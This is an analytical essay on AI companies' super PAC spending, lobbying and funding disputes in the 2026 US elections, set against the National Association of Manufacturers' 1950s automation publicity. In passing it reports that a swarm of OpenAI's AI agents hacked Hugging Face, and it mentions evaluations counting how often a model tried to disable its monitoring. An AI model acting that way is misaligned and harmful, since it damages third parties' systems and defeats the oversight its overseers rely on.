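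The posters were based on a theory, then popular among communication researchers, that people who saw emotional messages often enough would change their attitudes without noticing. Under this theory, workers did not have to agree with a poster for it to influence them. This helped poster sellers, because it implied that the response to an ineffective poster was to print more.

Machines featured more prominently in NAM's publicity once it moved into television. *Industry on Parade*, a weekly fifteen-minute programme, began in October 1950. NAM's director of radio and television, G. W. Johnstone, developed it with a manager at NBC News. Each episode had three or four short films about American manufacturing, along with announcements praising a free economy. By 1956 more than 270 American stations carried it, and it also aired in eight foreign languages in 15 countries, according to Hagley Library's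 *Industry on Parade* (2018). It won a Peabody Award for broadcasting and ran into the 1960s.

NAM wanted the programme to show "the marvels of our industrial techniques in operation", how they raised living standards, and how well industry looked after its employees. Its list of aims does not mention people whom machines had replaced, unless they come under the "difficult problems" that industry had "faced and solved". The series was on the air throughout the automation debate. NAM also made its case in a pamphlet, "Calling all jobs", which argued that machines create work. Readers could check the pamphlet's figures and disagree, which is much harder to do with a film of a machine doing something impressive.

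In 1955 NAM sent a free exhibition called "Americade" around the country. Over 100,000 people saw it that year in eight road shows and two New York showings, according to Hagley Library's *Americade Traveling Exposition* (2017). It showed the United States as it might look in 1975, with prefabricated houses built in a day, fully automatic kitchens, solar heating and video telephones. Visitors could sit at the controls of a spaceship and choose a destination. Other exhibits covered job opportunities, productivity and profit, and NAM used half of the show to argue that none of this would happen without free enterprise.

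NAM's forecast of 220 million Americans by 1975 was close to the actual figure of about 216 million, but the rocket travel it predicted for ordinary people is still not available. Americade showed automation in the visitor's own kitchen, where nobody loses wages because of it. General Motors had used much the same approach in its 1939 Futurama ride.

Hagley's histories do not give the cost of the programme or the exhibition. The best guide to what NAM could spend is its 1937 publicity, which was worth close to $90 million in today's money, including the space and airtime that media owners gave it. That is slightly more than the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on House and Senate races in the whole 2026 election cycle, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). But little of NAM's publicity in 1937 concerned machines.

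### The AI networks and their donors

AI companies lobbied in 2023 and 2024, and several fought California's SB 1047 in 2024, but heavy election spending came later. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), it began in late 2024 with gifts aimed at President Trump's incoming administration. The Center, a non-profit that wants stricter rules on election money, counted over $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors had given to super PACs and non-profits by September 2026.

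Most of the election spending went to two networks. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. According to federal filings cited by Koltai (2026) in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, it has received $125 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's two founders, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, and its best-known donor is Anthropic. Both networks have one arm for Democratic races and another for Republican ones.

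| Organisation | Type | Money disclosed | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | $125 million from the donors above | Funds its affiliates |
| Think Big | Super PAC | $20 million from Leading the Future | Democratic races |
| American Mission | Super PAC | $20 million from Leading the Future | Republican races |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) non-profit | $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025 | Advertises and signs up supporters |
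| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) non-profit | $40 million from Anthropic | Funds its affiliates and campaigns on AI policy |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Super PAC | $15.4 million from Public First Action | Democratic races |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Super PAC | $7.9 million from Public First Action | Republican races |
| American Technology Excellence Project and other Meta committees | Political committees | About $65 million from Meta | State races |

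Meta chose state elections because state legislatures were writing most of the new rules on AI. Its committees back industry-friendly candidates from both parties, and the company cites the risk of conflicting state laws as its reason. Chenoweth (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that by August 2026 the two main networks were also spending on state contests. Leading the Future helped fund a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. Totals for congressional races exclude this spending.

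Meta's $65 million and a $1 million gift from Anthropic's Dario Amodei bring the disclosed total, including the main donors' sums, to about $230 million. The real total is higher, because Public First Action, which wants AI companies to be more open, does not publish its donors. It said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic had given it $20 million, so three-quarters of its money came from unnamed donors. Its head, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, told CNBC that they include employees of OpenAI and Google (CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026)). Citation Needed calls Anthropic the network's chief funder, which may be right, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

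Anthropic announced its gift to Public First Action publicly and stipulated that the group could not spend it on elections. The condition restricts the group less than it seems to, because the gift can replace other money. If Public First Action has $80 million and would have spent $20 million on educating the public anyway, Anthropic's gift covers that and frees $20 million of other money for campaigns. The group did have non-election work to pay for, including a $15 million project, launched in July, to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

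Leading the Future discloses its main donors but gives little useful information about its suppliers. American Mission has paid $17.4 million to one new Delaware company, and Think Big has paid $21.3 million to another, for work ranging from ad production to consulting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. The two companies were registered on the same day and list mail centres as their addresses. In May the Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that this arrangement hides who did the work. Leading the Future says its methods are legal. The commission has too few members to rule on the complaint, so it was still unresolved when people voted in 2026.

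The network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its super PACs reported $50.8 million in filings through the end of that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The larger figure also covered affiliated non-profits, as NOTUS (2026) noted, and probably included pledges. Announcing a large total can help a group impress legislators even before the money arrives.

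### What the advertisements talked about

In Utah, Think Big told Democrats that its candidate, Ben McAdams, had "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's political movement. In Texas, American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both advertisements. Public First's committees did the same in Texas, praising or attacking Trump depending on which party's voters they were addressing. Koltai, who studied more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat, found that such advertisements often did not mention AI.

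In February, NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* described the first industry-funded advertisements as being about everything except AI. Their subjects were mostly immigration and health care. ArcaMax quoted an Oregon advertisement that praised Representative Val Hoyle for "standing up to big pharma".

A committee that wants allies in Congress needs them to win, and AI policy wins few votes. The cost of living and the economy were the most common subject of online advertisements that made an argument in the 2026 congressional races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said the debate about AI was still in its early stages.

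AI was also becoming a political liability for candidates the industry supported. A poll in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio found that about three-quarters of likely voters would be less inclined to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC was helping. A rival super PAC that wants tougher regulation paid for the poll, so the exact figure is open to some doubt. But the result is consistent with a Gallup finding that 70 percent of Americans oppose building AI data centres near them.

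This publicity is much less open about its sponsors' aims than NAM's was. Anybody who watched *Industry on Parade* could guess from the title what the sponsor wanted. A Utah Democrat who saw the McAdams advertisement could not tell that it came from a network seeking light regulation of AI, or that the same donors were paying for the opposite message in Texas. Single-issue groups have long used such methods, and the candidates may well have deserved the praise, but voters cannot weigh a sponsor's interest without knowing what it is.

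Non-profit groups ran the advertisements that did discuss AI. Build American AI asked people to help the country "beat China" and keep jobs at home by giving their contact details, and described the 500,000 people who did so as a grassroots movement. It had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on the advertisements, or about a dollar for each supporter, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. Some of the wording, such as "Congress must act now", suggested that the group wanted regulation. The only mention of regulation that Transformer could find on the group's website was in a draft letter asking legislators to remove unnecessary rules. Transformer also criticised Public First Action for claiming to fight "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was a company valued at $380 billion.

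Build American AI is the part of this campaign most like NAM, because it tried to change public opinion about a technology. In May the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the large technology companies, accused the network of paying for social media advertisements aimed at left-leaning women without disclosing who was behind them. NAM's employee leaflets raised a milder form of this problem, because a worker who found one in a pay packet might have thought it was the employer's own opinion.

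### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

The two networks took opposite sides in only one race in the first half of 2026, the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. One of the candidates, Alex Bores, was a member of the New York State Assembly who had helped write the RAISE Act, a state law that requires the largest AI developers to take safety precautions and report serious incidents.

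Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million in his favour, according to Stan. Bores lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) put the two networks' spending on Bores at $21.3 million, slightly less than Stan's figures and about two-fifths of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries.

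Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, but it is hard to attribute the result to its spending. Counting only AI money, Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by nearly two to one, and he still lost. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an ally in the seat. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". A beaten candidate has reason to say this, but other evidence supports it. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who had also pushed for AI safety rules, won his primary, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that candidates calling for such rules had not been silenced.

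The network may have meant its spending to influence other legislators. A legislator in another state who hopes to run for Congress might drop a planned AI bill after reading that one sponsor of such a bill faced $8 million of hostile advertising, and nobody would count that as a result of the spending. By July, Leading the Future had spent nearly all of its opposition money against Bores, which is consistent with a warning to others. Yet Carson told CNBC that he was seeing more AI bills in Congress. Comparing the number of AI bills in state legislatures next spring with the number in 2026 would be a better test of this effect than either side's opinion.

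Leading the Future follows a model set by the crypto industry and shares a strategist with that industry's super PAC, Fairshake. Fairshake spent heavily in 2024 and took credit for the defeat of Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who had favoured strict rules for crypto. Congress later passed a law that the industry wanted.

### The results in November

Both networks did well in the primaries. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed by early July, 25 had won, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. All of Public First's candidates had won except Bores.

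A high win rate proves little, because a committee can choose candidates who would win without help. If it gives money to 28 people who each have a 95 percent chance of winning, it should expect 26 or 27 winners even if the money has no effect. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of the 18 competitive races. In Ohio the crypto industry spent $64 million trying to keep Brown out of the Senate, and he won.

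A week before the general election, Sledge calculated that the AI networks had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested races for that election. Leading the Future's main exception was South Carolina, where its affiliates spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won.

Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about data centres influenced several important races. On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Its own success was more limited than this implied, because most of the Republicans that either network backed in the closest races lost.

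These results don't establish that AI money hurt the candidates it supported. Republicans did badly generally, so a committee that backed them in close races would have lost many of those races whatever the source of its money. Testing whether AI money hurt would require comparing Graham with Republicans in similar states who received none. The sums were also relatively small. Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on congressional races, by Semblen's count, and the AI super PACs' $79 million was about 2 percent of that.

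Even so, the donors have reason to be displeased. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and ended the campaign with just over $20 million. White argues that much of these committees' power comes from politicians' fear of them, and politicians have less reason to fear a committee that has just lost its largest competitive race.

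### Lobbying in the third quarter

Lobbying gets less attention than election spending and continues between elections. OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA together spent about $7.5 million lobbying the federal government in the third quarter of 2026. This was 22 percent more than in the second quarter and nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. These figures exclude Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, whose lobbying covers many other subjects.

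By late June, groups that favoured AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the elections, and groups that favoured lighter regulation had spent $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). These figures contradict Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". He may be closer to the truth on lobbying. Companies have many bills to lobby on, since members of Congress have introduced at least 99 related to AI, but the quarterly lobbying totals do not show which side a company took, and Anthropic and NVIDIA often disagree.

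### The fight over state laws

Much of the money concerns pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, but California and New York have, and other states are considering their own.

The effect of pre-emption depends on its form. Suppose one state makes AI companies report a serious incident within 72 hours, another allows 15 days, and the other 48 have no rule. Congress then sets a 30-day limit.

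- If the federal limit replaces state laws, companies have 30 days everywhere. People in 48 states gain a rule, and people in two states lose a stricter one.
- If the federal limit is only a minimum, the two states keep their shorter deadlines.
- If Congress cancels state laws without passing a rule of its own, nobody has a deadline.

Under the second arrangement, a company that sells the same model nationwide must in practice report every serious incident within 72 hours, because one of the two states requires it. A single strict state can therefore set the rule for the whole country. This is the industry's main complaint and the reason many safety campaigners defend state laws so strongly.

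Republicans have tried several times to get the third version, or something close to it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot cancel a state law by order. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, told CNBC in the summer of 2026 that overriding state laws was "going to be the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, who helps lead the House Democrats' commission on AI, replied that both parties disliked "preempting with nothing".

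The two networks' positions on federal pre-emption of state laws are closer than their advertisements against each other's candidates suggest. Josh Vlasto, one of the leaders of Leading the Future, says it wants a "broad, national, consistent framework". He denies that it opposes state laws, and points out that it supports the final version of the RAISE Act, whose reporting rules and penalties New York's governor had weakened. Carson says pre-emption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law. They disagree about what should happen to state laws until then. Companies have a reason to accept a substantive federal rule while state laws remain in force, but could wait indefinitely if Congress suspended those laws first.

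Leading the Future's case would be much stronger if it published the national rules it wants. Transformer found that neither the network nor Build American AI had given concrete details. Vlasto argues for urgency because people are adopting AI quickly and at scale. That is a good reason to pass a federal law soon, but it doesn't establish what the law should contain. The network's other aims are clearer. The Washington Post's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in US midterms* (2025) reported at the network's launch that its backers also wanted to quash the debate about whether AI might overpower humanity.

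Anthropic says it gave money because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while large sums flowed to groups on the other side. Its critics suspect that it wants rules that would suit its own business. The state laws in question apply only to the largest developers, so they would do little to protect Anthropic from start-ups, although safety rules in general tend to cost small companies more, relative to income, than large ones. The laws might give Anthropic an advantage over rivals that have spent less on safety, but that advantage would come from doing what the laws intend.

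The Campaign Legal Center objects to both networks equally. It argues that a few very rich donors are drowning out everyone else, and it wants fuller disclosure, a stricter separation between super PACs and candidates, and an end to the court rulings that allow unlimited spending. Its case for these changes is stronger than its claim about donors after November, when voters seem to have had little trouble making themselves heard about data centres, and disclosure would help regardless of which side had won.

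Congress has not passed a pre-emption law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), none of the three main proposals to regulate the most capable AI models would override stronger state laws. Republicans keep their majority until the new Congress meets in January, so they could still attach pre-emption to a bill that has to pass before then. After that they would need Democratic votes, and Democrats would probably insist on a federal rule strict enough for Lieu to consider it substantive.

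## Arguments over who pays whom

In the AI debate, payments are often the main complaint, whereas John McDermott's attack on Harvard's technology programme did not depend on IBM's money. Since 2023 journalists, the White House, OpenAI, and campaigners for and against regulation have all tried to discredit opponents by pointing to their donors. Much of the funding is well documented, but the accusers usually also claim that the donor decided what the recipient said, and they have much less evidence for that.

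### Fellows in Congress and in newsrooms

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the biggest funder of non-profits that work on AI safety. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give mainly through Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It has given away $7 billion and was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Much of this money goes to global health and farm animals, so the totals are a poor guide to its spending on AI.

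Politico's 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of technology specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had also given $15.5 million to the think tank RAND in spring 2023, and $97 million since 2019 to a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

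Open Philanthropy also had ties to AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. One of Open Philanthropy's programme officers sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had joined Anthropic by February 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported.

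Critics complained that the fellows and think tanks would steer Congress towards licences for advanced AI, which only rich companies could easily obtain. They also said that talk of extinction would distract legislators from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Horizon's director replied that the programme does not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or choose which offices fellows join. RAND said its rules stop any funder from influencing its findings. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, argued that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and leave smaller firms alone.

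One document supports the charge that fellows were selected for their views. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", although it also said it valued ideological diversity. Nobody has shown that a fellow changed a bill. It is also doubtful that the network was pushing for licences to benefit Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI did call for licences, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them in June 2023 because they looked "like picking winners".

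The arguments then extended to journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places and pays reporters in newsrooms such as NBC News, Bloomberg and the Guardian. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* found that the programme grew from 7 fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, and that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, said the fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy.

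The Washington Examiner's evidence of influence was that the fellows often wrote about AI safety and regulation, but so did most people who covered AI in 2025. A fairer test would compare their stories with those of other AI reporters at the same outlets. The Examiner's own examples also fit badly with the complaint of 2023, because many of them concern present harms such as deepfakes, bigotry in AI models, chatbots and self-harm, and the energy that data centres use. Donors who wanted reporters to ignore those subjects in favour of extinction would not have wanted these stories.

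The sums are growing. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a non-profit close to the AI safety movement was preparing in October 2026 to spend $10 million on coverage of AI.

### The White House and Anthropic

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI policy, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators serve the industry they are meant to govern. Sacks was answering a post by Clark, and also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). He also complained that Anthropic kept Democratic-aligned staff to lobby for President Biden's old AI policies, Digital Journal reported.

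Dario Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53, the California law it had endorsed, exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. The law's text contains that exemption, which seriously weakens the claim about start-ups that he was answering.

Anthropic made its largest known political gifts after the accusation, giving $40 million to Public First Action. In explaining its support, Anthropic called for governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties, and slow or block the release of dangerous models. Those powers would apply to Anthropic too, but it could still favor them out of self-interest if it expected to pass the tests more easily than its competitors. The proposal is therefore consistent with both a sincere motive and a selfish one, and Sacks offered no evidence to distinguish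 them. Sacks was also a technology investor, and critics soon raised the same kind of question about the AI companies in his portfolio.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI used the courts to ask who was funding its critics. In August 2025 it served two subpoenas on Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees that had worked on SB 53, and on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin (Krietzberg 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). Among other things, OpenAI wanted Calvin's private communications about the bill. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy came to the door at dinner time (thezvi, *OpenAI #15*). He waited until Governor Newsom had signed the bill to speak publicly, then accused OpenAI of intimidation (Goldman 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*).

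The Midas Project, another small critic, received a nearly identical demand covering its communications with journalists, legislators and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI and Elon Musk were suing each other at the time, and OpenAI suspected competitors were behind the groups. OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the subpoenas were part of that case, that using a sheriff's deputy to serve them was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had only asked that it match other standards.

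No payment from Musk to either group has come to light. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that if OpenAI had asked, he would have answered "man I wish", according to The Decoder. OpenAI had some reason to ask Encode, which had filed a brief against OpenAI's restructuring in the Musk case, but a request about donors would have been enough. OpenAI also demanded messages about a state bill, and those could not show whether Musk was paying. That part of the demand is the best evidence for Calvin's reading, though it does not prove an intention to frighten anyone, since lawyers routinely ask for too much. Even without that intention, the effect on a tiny organisation may be much the same. Johnston complained that insurers turned his group down because of the news coverage.

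NBC's Tarbell fellow was one of the first reporters to cover the wider story. NBC told readers in one sentence that the Future of Life Institute, which appeared in the article, helped fund the centre that paid the fellow's salary. That disclosure gave readers what they needed to judge the article for themselves.

### The charges of September 2026

In September 2026, a resignation post by Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew more than 170 million views, and Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for AI development to slow down. Amodei proposed that each leading laboratory admit outside evaluators such as METR. Within days, the evaluators' funding became an issue.

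Kevin Bass, a blogger, made the fullest case in a post that nearly 6 million people had viewed by 19 September, according to 爱范儿's *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026), which adds that the AI scientist Yann LeCun had shared it. The argument of Bass (2026) runs as follows:

1. Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into a foundation, Good Ventures, where they grew from $500 million to over $7.7 billion in about 16 months.
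2. Good Ventures is the main source of money for METR, the Tarbell Center and many similar groups.
3. These groups cannot afford to let Anthropic fail.
4. Their warnings raise interest in Anthropic's models and create demand for regulation, which the same groups then supply.

The growth in value is believable, since Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in June 2026. At that rate, $500 million would have become about $7.8 billion, before allowing for newly issued shares. It is a little less certain who received the shares. The couple moved their stake to a non-profit in early 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but their spokesman would not name it, according to a New York Times article quoted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped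 Biden-era AI policy* describes the recipient as Moskovitz's own charity.

The link to METR is the weakest of the documented links. METR has long said that it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, so Bass's statement that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" is wrong if taken literally. In 2024, METR received a commitment of about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools money from many donors.

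The last two steps are inferences, and they conflict. People protecting the value of Anthropic's shares would not usually ask governments to block its product's release, or want the public to think the product might kill them. Bass answers that fear sells the models. That might be true of some buyers, but Moskovitz, the biggest shareholder involved, said in a statement published on the day Anthropic went public that Anthropic "and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing".

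OpenAI's behaviour is also hard to reconcile with Bass's account. When a swarm of its AI agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. OpenAI is Anthropic's closest rival and had good reason to avoid an investigator paid by Anthropic.

Two days after Bass's post, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) made a better argument that did not depend on the shares. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. METR's access also lasts only as long as Anthropic allows it. Readers can confirm each of these points, and together they justify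 more caution about METR than any sum in Bass's post.

Crozier (2026) brought the charge to the Washington Examiner's readers on 17 September in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. "Allies" is a loose description of Moskovitz, an investor who wants Anthropic to slow down, although he did help to start the company and had a non-voting seat at its board meetings. Four days later, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticised METR for its ties to the government rather than to Anthropic, objecting to its work with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government.

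Other accusers have relied on large totals. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, an advocacy report, puts Moskovitz at the centre of a network of donors. Citing the report, the New York Post said the network had spent $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion pledged. Only about $611 million, roughly a tenth of the money spent, had gone to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations. A blog post, *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, called the Post's article deceptive. The Post also quoted Nathan Leamer on the harm done by AI "doomerism". Leamer runs Build American AI, which gets money from the industry's own super PAC network.

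Conservatives who want regulation have met the same suspicion. More than 60 people loyal to President Trump, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter from the campaign Humans First asking him to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before their release. Some Trump allies wondered whether the campaign was a fake grassroots group because effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, had a part in its origins, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. Bannon's distrust of Silicon Valley probably did not depend on outside funding.

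### Donors with shares and companies that give directly

Company funding is easy to recognise. Anthropic pledged $200 million in June 2026 for research on AI's economic impact (ABC News, *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact*, 2026), and it also places fellows in non-profits under its own name, according to Fortune (2026). A philanthropist who holds AI shares is harder to identify as the source of a grant, because the grant carries a foundation's name.

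A company has a stronger hold over a group when it funds the group directly than when the money comes from a fund that owns the company's shares. For example, a group that tests AI models might receive $5 million a year from a fund that holds $8 billion of Anthropic shares and spends a tenth of its assets annually. If the group published a damning report that lowered Anthropic's share price by 5 percent, the fund's annual spending would fall from $800 million to $760 million, and the group would lose $250,000 if the fund spread the cut evenly. If Anthropic were paying the $5 million itself, it could withdraw all of it.

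This arithmetic does not account for how funders choose recipients. A fund with most of its wealth in one company may prefer, without discussing it, groups that want to make AI companies safer over groups that want to close them. Coefficient Giving could do more to address this concern. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who recommend grants to disclose their relationships and financial interests, and they may have to withdraw from a decision. The published summary does not mention AI shares held by the donors whose money they give away.

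Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". It is becoming less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, having directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. But Anthropic's executives like it, and they will soon have far more to give. The company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price set in November, according to Pollard (2026), *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Giving away a tenth of that each year would come to $11 billion, more than five times what Coefficient gave in 2026, though the founders will surely spend much of it on other causes.

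Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warned that independent scrutiny of AI was coming to depend on the share prices of AI companies. Bass's complaint is right on this point, and the problem will matter more in five years than it does now. Selling the funders' shares would fix it. The Ford Foundation sold its Ford stock long ago, so people no longer read its reports for signs of loyalty to the company.

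### How much a payment should change belief

Learning that someone has paid for a claim should make it less persuasive, by an amount that can be calculated. If 100 of 200 products are safe and the other 100 are dangerous, a product picked at random has a 50 percent chance of being safe before any review.

If a neutral reviewer assesses 100 safe products and 100 dangerous ones, and passes 90 of the safe and 20 of the dangerous, then 82 percent of the 110 products passed are safe. If a sponsored reviewer assesses the same products and passes 95 of the safe and 80 of the dangerous, only 54 percent of the 175 passed are safe.

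| Reviewer | Passes a safe product | Passes a dangerous product | Chance it is safe after a "safe" verdict | Chance it is safe after a "dangerous" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Sponsored | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |

The sponsored verdict is nearly worthless because the sponsored reviewer passes unsafe products almost as often as safe ones (third column). Both reviewers pass almost every safe product, so the value of their verdicts depends on how often they also pass unsafe ones.

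These rates are invented but not extreme. In Barnes and Bero's comparison, reviewers with tobacco ties found passive smoking harmless even more often than this sponsored reviewer passes dangerous products. Nobody has measured the equivalent rates for AI, so readers have to guess them, and honest readers can guess differently.

The example also shows the limits of what an accuser can achieve. A reader who believed the verdict and then learns who sponsored it should fall back from 82 percent to 54, and no further, because the fact that a reviewer was paid is not evidence that the product is dangerous. Similarly, proof that Moskovitz paid for every warning about AI would return a reader to roughly where they were before hearing the warnings, but it would not show that AI is safe.

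### Warnings against the speaker's interest

The last column of the table shows why people trust admissions. The sponsored reviewer calls 20 of the dangerous products dangerous, but only 5 of the safe ones. So 20 of the 25 products that get a warning, or 80 percent, are dangerous. The reviewer's warning moves belief by 30 points, compared with 4 points for a reassurance.

When OpenAI's subpoenas became public, Joshua Achiam, who led a team at the company, wrote that they did not seem great and that saying so might put his career at risk. His remark deserves weight because he clearly had something to lose by making it.

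A whole company's interest is much harder to identify. Suppose a manufacturer profits from alarm because it impresses investors or brings rules that hurt rivals. It might call 60 of 100 safe products dangerous, along with 80 products that really are dangerous. Then 80 of its 140 warnings, or 57 percent, would be true, and a reader who took a warning as an admission against the company's interest would be badly misled.

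A reader who cannot tell which kind of company gave the warning, and considers both equally likely beforehand, should average the two cases, weighted by how often each kind gives warnings. The chance of danger is then 61 percent, much closer to 57 than to 80, because companies that like to give warnings give most of them.

This was the underlying dispute between Sacks and Amodei. Anthropic's warnings are strong evidence if they lose the company customers and goodwill, but weak evidence if Sacks was right about its strategy. The events of 2026 support both readings. AI companies toned down their forecasts of job losses as their share sales approached, which suggests they thought such talk was bad for business. But Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and two months later investors valued Anthropic at a record $1.5 trillion, so that warning cannot have done it much harm.

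### When the author's income does not matter

Philosophers have long objected to judging arguments by who funds them, because an argument is sound or unsound whoever makes it, and attacking the author's income avoids the argument. The objection holds for reasoning that readers can check. The formula showing that a better machine adds jobs to an industry when demand is elastic enough would be just as valid in a NAM pamphlet. Levine was paid to speak for Open Philanthropy, but anyone can test the claim that licensing would burden large companies most by checking who the bill requires to apply.

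Judging work on its merits, regardless of who paid for it, works less well for reported data. If an evaluator reports how often a model tried to disable its monitoring, readers cannot rerun the tests. They have to rely on the evaluator, so it matters who could have changed the number or stopped its release.

Selected evidence is the hardest case, because every piece of it may be true. Suppose a manufacturer hires five neutral, independent reviewers and publishes one favourable report without mentioning the other four. If the product is safe, at least one reviewer will almost certainly pass it. If it is dangerous, each has a 20 percent chance of passing it by mistake, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. The published report should therefore raise belief in the product's safety only to about 60 percent, not 82, even though its author was honest and its methods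 were sound. Even a careful reader could not detect this problem from the report alone, and would have to know that the manufacturer commissioned five.

Bass claims in the post that Good Ventures holds the shares, which others can check because a private foundation has to list its investments on its tax return. Bass also argues that METR would go easy on Anthropic to protect those shares, and readers can judge that argument without knowing who, if anyone, pays Bass.

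## Effects on the debate about AI safety

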